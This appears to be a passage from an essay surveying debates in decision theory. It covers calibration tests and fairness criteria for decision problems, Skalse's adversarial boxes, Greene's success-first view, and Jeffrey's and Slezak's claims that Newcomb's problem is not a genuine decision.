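The original Newcomb's problem passes the test. The post's figures are $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, which favor taking one. A causal decision theorist would value taking both boxes at $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the contents, and the problem passes on those figures too. So the test classes the problem as ordinary but doesn't help anyone decide which boxes to take. Skalse's boxes also pass, because the agent has nothing further to learn about them.

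Some everyday dealings, however, fail the test. Suppose a used car is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound one is worth $8,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a buyer, and a faulty one is worth nothing to anybody. If buyers know that the owner can't tell which it is, competition between them pushes the price up to $5,000. She sells, because the car is worth only $4,000 to her on average. If instead buyers know that a mechanic has told her which it is, and that she can't prove what he said, she can't sell the car. She would part with a sound car only for $8,000 or more, and no buyer will pay that for a car that may be faulty. At any lower price, she would sell only a faulty one, so buyers offer nothing. The free information leaves her $1,000 worse off on average, because she keeps a car she could have sold for $5,000.

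A commenter on the post added that the theorem assumes unlimited computation. An agent with limited time can do worse just because she has more to consider. If one option in ten is worth anything and she can examine only nine, she will miss it one time in ten.

### Problems that no such agent could be in

Abram Demski argues that some decision problems are wrongly posed, at least for certain agents. He defines a decision problem as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a result. The function can call the procedure on several situations, real or imagined, but can't read its code. A commenter on *Example decision theory problem* had proposed a similar rule and concluded that Agent Simulates Predictor is ill-posed. One can then insert a procedure into the problem and check whether the beliefs that the story gives the agent are true. If they are, Demski calls the problem calibrated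 for that procedure. If they aren't, he thinks it unfair to blame the procedure for its answer, because the story gave it an incorrect description of the problem.

Demski's main example is the smoking lesion. If everyone in the story follows CDT and likes smoking, everyone smokes, with or without the lesion. Smoking is then no evidence of the lesion, and the 20% figure for abstainers applies to no one. An agent who knows she follows CDT therefore can't believe the statistics apply to her. This makes the problem miscalibrated for CDT, though it might be calibrated for some other procedure. Demski would compare two procedures only on problems calibrated for both.

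How counterfactual mugging is classified depends on how strictly one applies the test. Demski describes a looser version, in which Omega may ask what the agent would do after seeing something that never happens. Paying is then the better policy. In a stricter version, the agent must know, whenever Omega consults her, that she may exist only in Omega's imagination. She can account for this when she updates on what she sees, so she has less need of UDT. Demski leans towards the looser version because it covers more problems. He concedes that even under that version, UDT supplies a best procedure for each problem but no single procedure that is best for all of them, because it needs the right starting beliefs.

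Oddly, the test counts a loss at Skalse's boxes against FDT but not against CDT. In the version built for CDT, if the agent thinks the opaque box is probably full, CDT permits taking it, so it is empty. If she thinks it is probably empty, she takes the transparent box, so the opaque one is full. If she thinks the two equally likely, CDT permits either choice, so the opaque box is certainly empty. None of these beliefs matches what is in the box, so the problem is miscalibrated for CDT and the agent's loss doesn't count. In the version built for FDT, an FDT agent can correctly believe that the opaque box is full and still take the transparent one, for the same reason that she leaves the $1,000 when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Her loss counts because that problem is calibrated.

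The calibration requirement also excludes ordinary mistakes. A walker who puts the chance of rain at 10% when it is 30% is in a miscalibrated problem, but people make mistakes like this every day. Lewis demands that a theory also guide partly rational agents. Demski answers that nobody designing an agent would build in flaws on purpose. He accepts that calibration is unrealistic and regards it as a stand-in for guarantees about what an agent can learn.

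### Judging procedures by the problems one expects

Wei Dai doubts that a definition of fairness would be very useful. He would instead look for the procedure that makes the best trade-offs across the problems agents will actually face. He also suggests combining theories. If one theory does well on problems like Agent Simulates Predictor and badly on others, and a second does the reverse, a combined procedure could identify the kind of problem it faces and then use the appropriate theory.

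The combined procedure doesn't escape the evil problems, because Skalse's recipe works on it too. Even if it recognises the boxes for what they are, it must hand them to some method, and it then permits whatever that method permits. It therefore loses to a rival, as XDT did.

The combined procedure could work on Agent Simulates Predictor only if it identifies the problem without simulating the predictor, and if the predictor can foresee which theory the procedure will use. It would then gain $999,000 over the UDT agent, but lose $1,000 at the boxes built to defeat it. By Dai's standard, the combined procedure is better unless such boxes are more than 999 times as common as Agent Simulates Predictor. Applying that standard requires an estimate of how common the boxes are, and nobody has one for a being like No-mega.

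The person Dai was answering thought definitions of fairness had been useful anyway, because one class of fair problems led to CDT and another to TDT. A commenter on jaek's post gave another reason to study unrealistic problems, using an analogy from algebra. The general formula for solving cubic equations can pass through complex numbers even when only real answers make sense, and it is still the best way to find them. Likewise, finding a theory that works with mind readers might be the quickest way to find one that works without them. The analogy is imperfect because anyone can check a real solution by putting it back into the equation, but there is no equally simple way to check a decision theory's advice outside the narrow class of problems where all the theories agree.

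*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) also judges theories by results, but limits which results count. Greene compares the decision theorist to a scientist testing a drug, who changes one thing, holds the rest fixed and measures the effect. If we change only the act in Newcomb's problem, the contents of the boxes stay the same and taking both brings $1,000 more. If we instead change the agent's theory before the forecast is made, the forecast changes too, and theories that recommend taking one box do better. Greene thinks one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about which to vary, and favours varying the theory. In the smoking lesion problem, changing the theory doesn't change who has the lesion, so theories that recommend smoking do better.

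In the idealised case, a proper trial gives the agent accurate beliefs and unlimited power to calculate, and its rewards don't essentially refer to the agent's own theory. If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, that is no evidence against CDT, just as a flu treatment doesn't become ineffective because someone poisons the patients who receive it. Greene also excludes cases in which the prediction came too early for the agent's theory to affect it, such as before her birth, because such a trial would measure whatever produced the agent. This handles Schwarz's Procreation case well, since the father chose before his daughter existed. But it makes the date of the prediction crucial in Newcomb's problem, even though the agent may have the same evidence and face the same boxes whenever the prediction was made.

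Skalse's boxes meet Greene's conditions, because their contents depend on what XDT advises, no matter who is choosing. Greene suspected that no theory does best in every proper trial, and Skalse's argument supports this. Agent Simulates Predictor is a more awkward case for Greene, because the agent loses the million by using the unlimited calculation he allows her. For agents with limited time, Greene would specify a set of problems, the agent's abilities and a deadline, then pick the theory with the best weighted average across the problems. This is close to Dai's proposal.

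### Denying that Newcomb's problem is a decision

Richard Jeffrey built his decision theory without causal notions, so Newcomb's problem was the standard objection to it. He spent years trying to answer the objection, then concluded late in life that the problem isn't a genuine decision. He thought the agent has so much evidence linking her acts to the state of the world that she can't see herself as choosing freely. He compared such problems to M. C. Escher's picture of a staircase that keeps climbing yet returns to where it began.

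This may be plausible when the predictor is nearly perfect. But Skalse pointed out in a comment on jaek's post that CDT and EDT can disagree even when the predictor does only slightly better than a coin toss. If the predictor is right 51% of the time, EDT values taking one box at $510,000 and taking both at $491,000, so the EDT agent still takes one. A predictor this unreliable would hardly stop anyone from regarding the choice as their own.

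Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, tries to make Jeffrey's comparison precise. The agent wants to do the opposite of what the demon predicts, and the demon predicts whatever the agent chooses. Together, these give "I choose the opposite of what I choose", which resembles the liar paradox, the sentence that asserts its own falsehood. For Slezak, the demon only reflects the agent's decision back at her, so she is playing a prisoner's dilemma against herself. In his view, there is no right number of boxes to take, and the puzzle has nothing to do with rationality.

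A commenter on *Ordinary and unordinary decision theory* describes a program that produces this contradiction by running Omega's prediction algorithm on itself and then doing the opposite. No such algorithm can predict the program correctly. The commenter adds that the usual stories avoid this by making Omega too large for the agent to simulate. Slezak's argument seems to fit that program better than it fits Newcomb's problem. An agent who takes one box isn't trying to defy the demon, and the demon can foresee that choice without contradiction. Slezak's demon is also right only 95% of the time, so an agent could defy it successfully without contradicting the story.

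Slezak also rejects attempts to explain the demon's success by a common cause, such as an earlier brain state that leads to both the forecast and the choice. He thinks they replace the puzzle with a different one. But he then proposes a laboratory version in which electrodes on the scalp detect brain activity that begins about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding, and a computer uses it to determine whether to put the million in the box. The same activity would lead to both the payment and the choice, which looks very like the common cause he rejects. Real people could take part in this experiment, and those whose brains were preparing to take one box would leave with the million.
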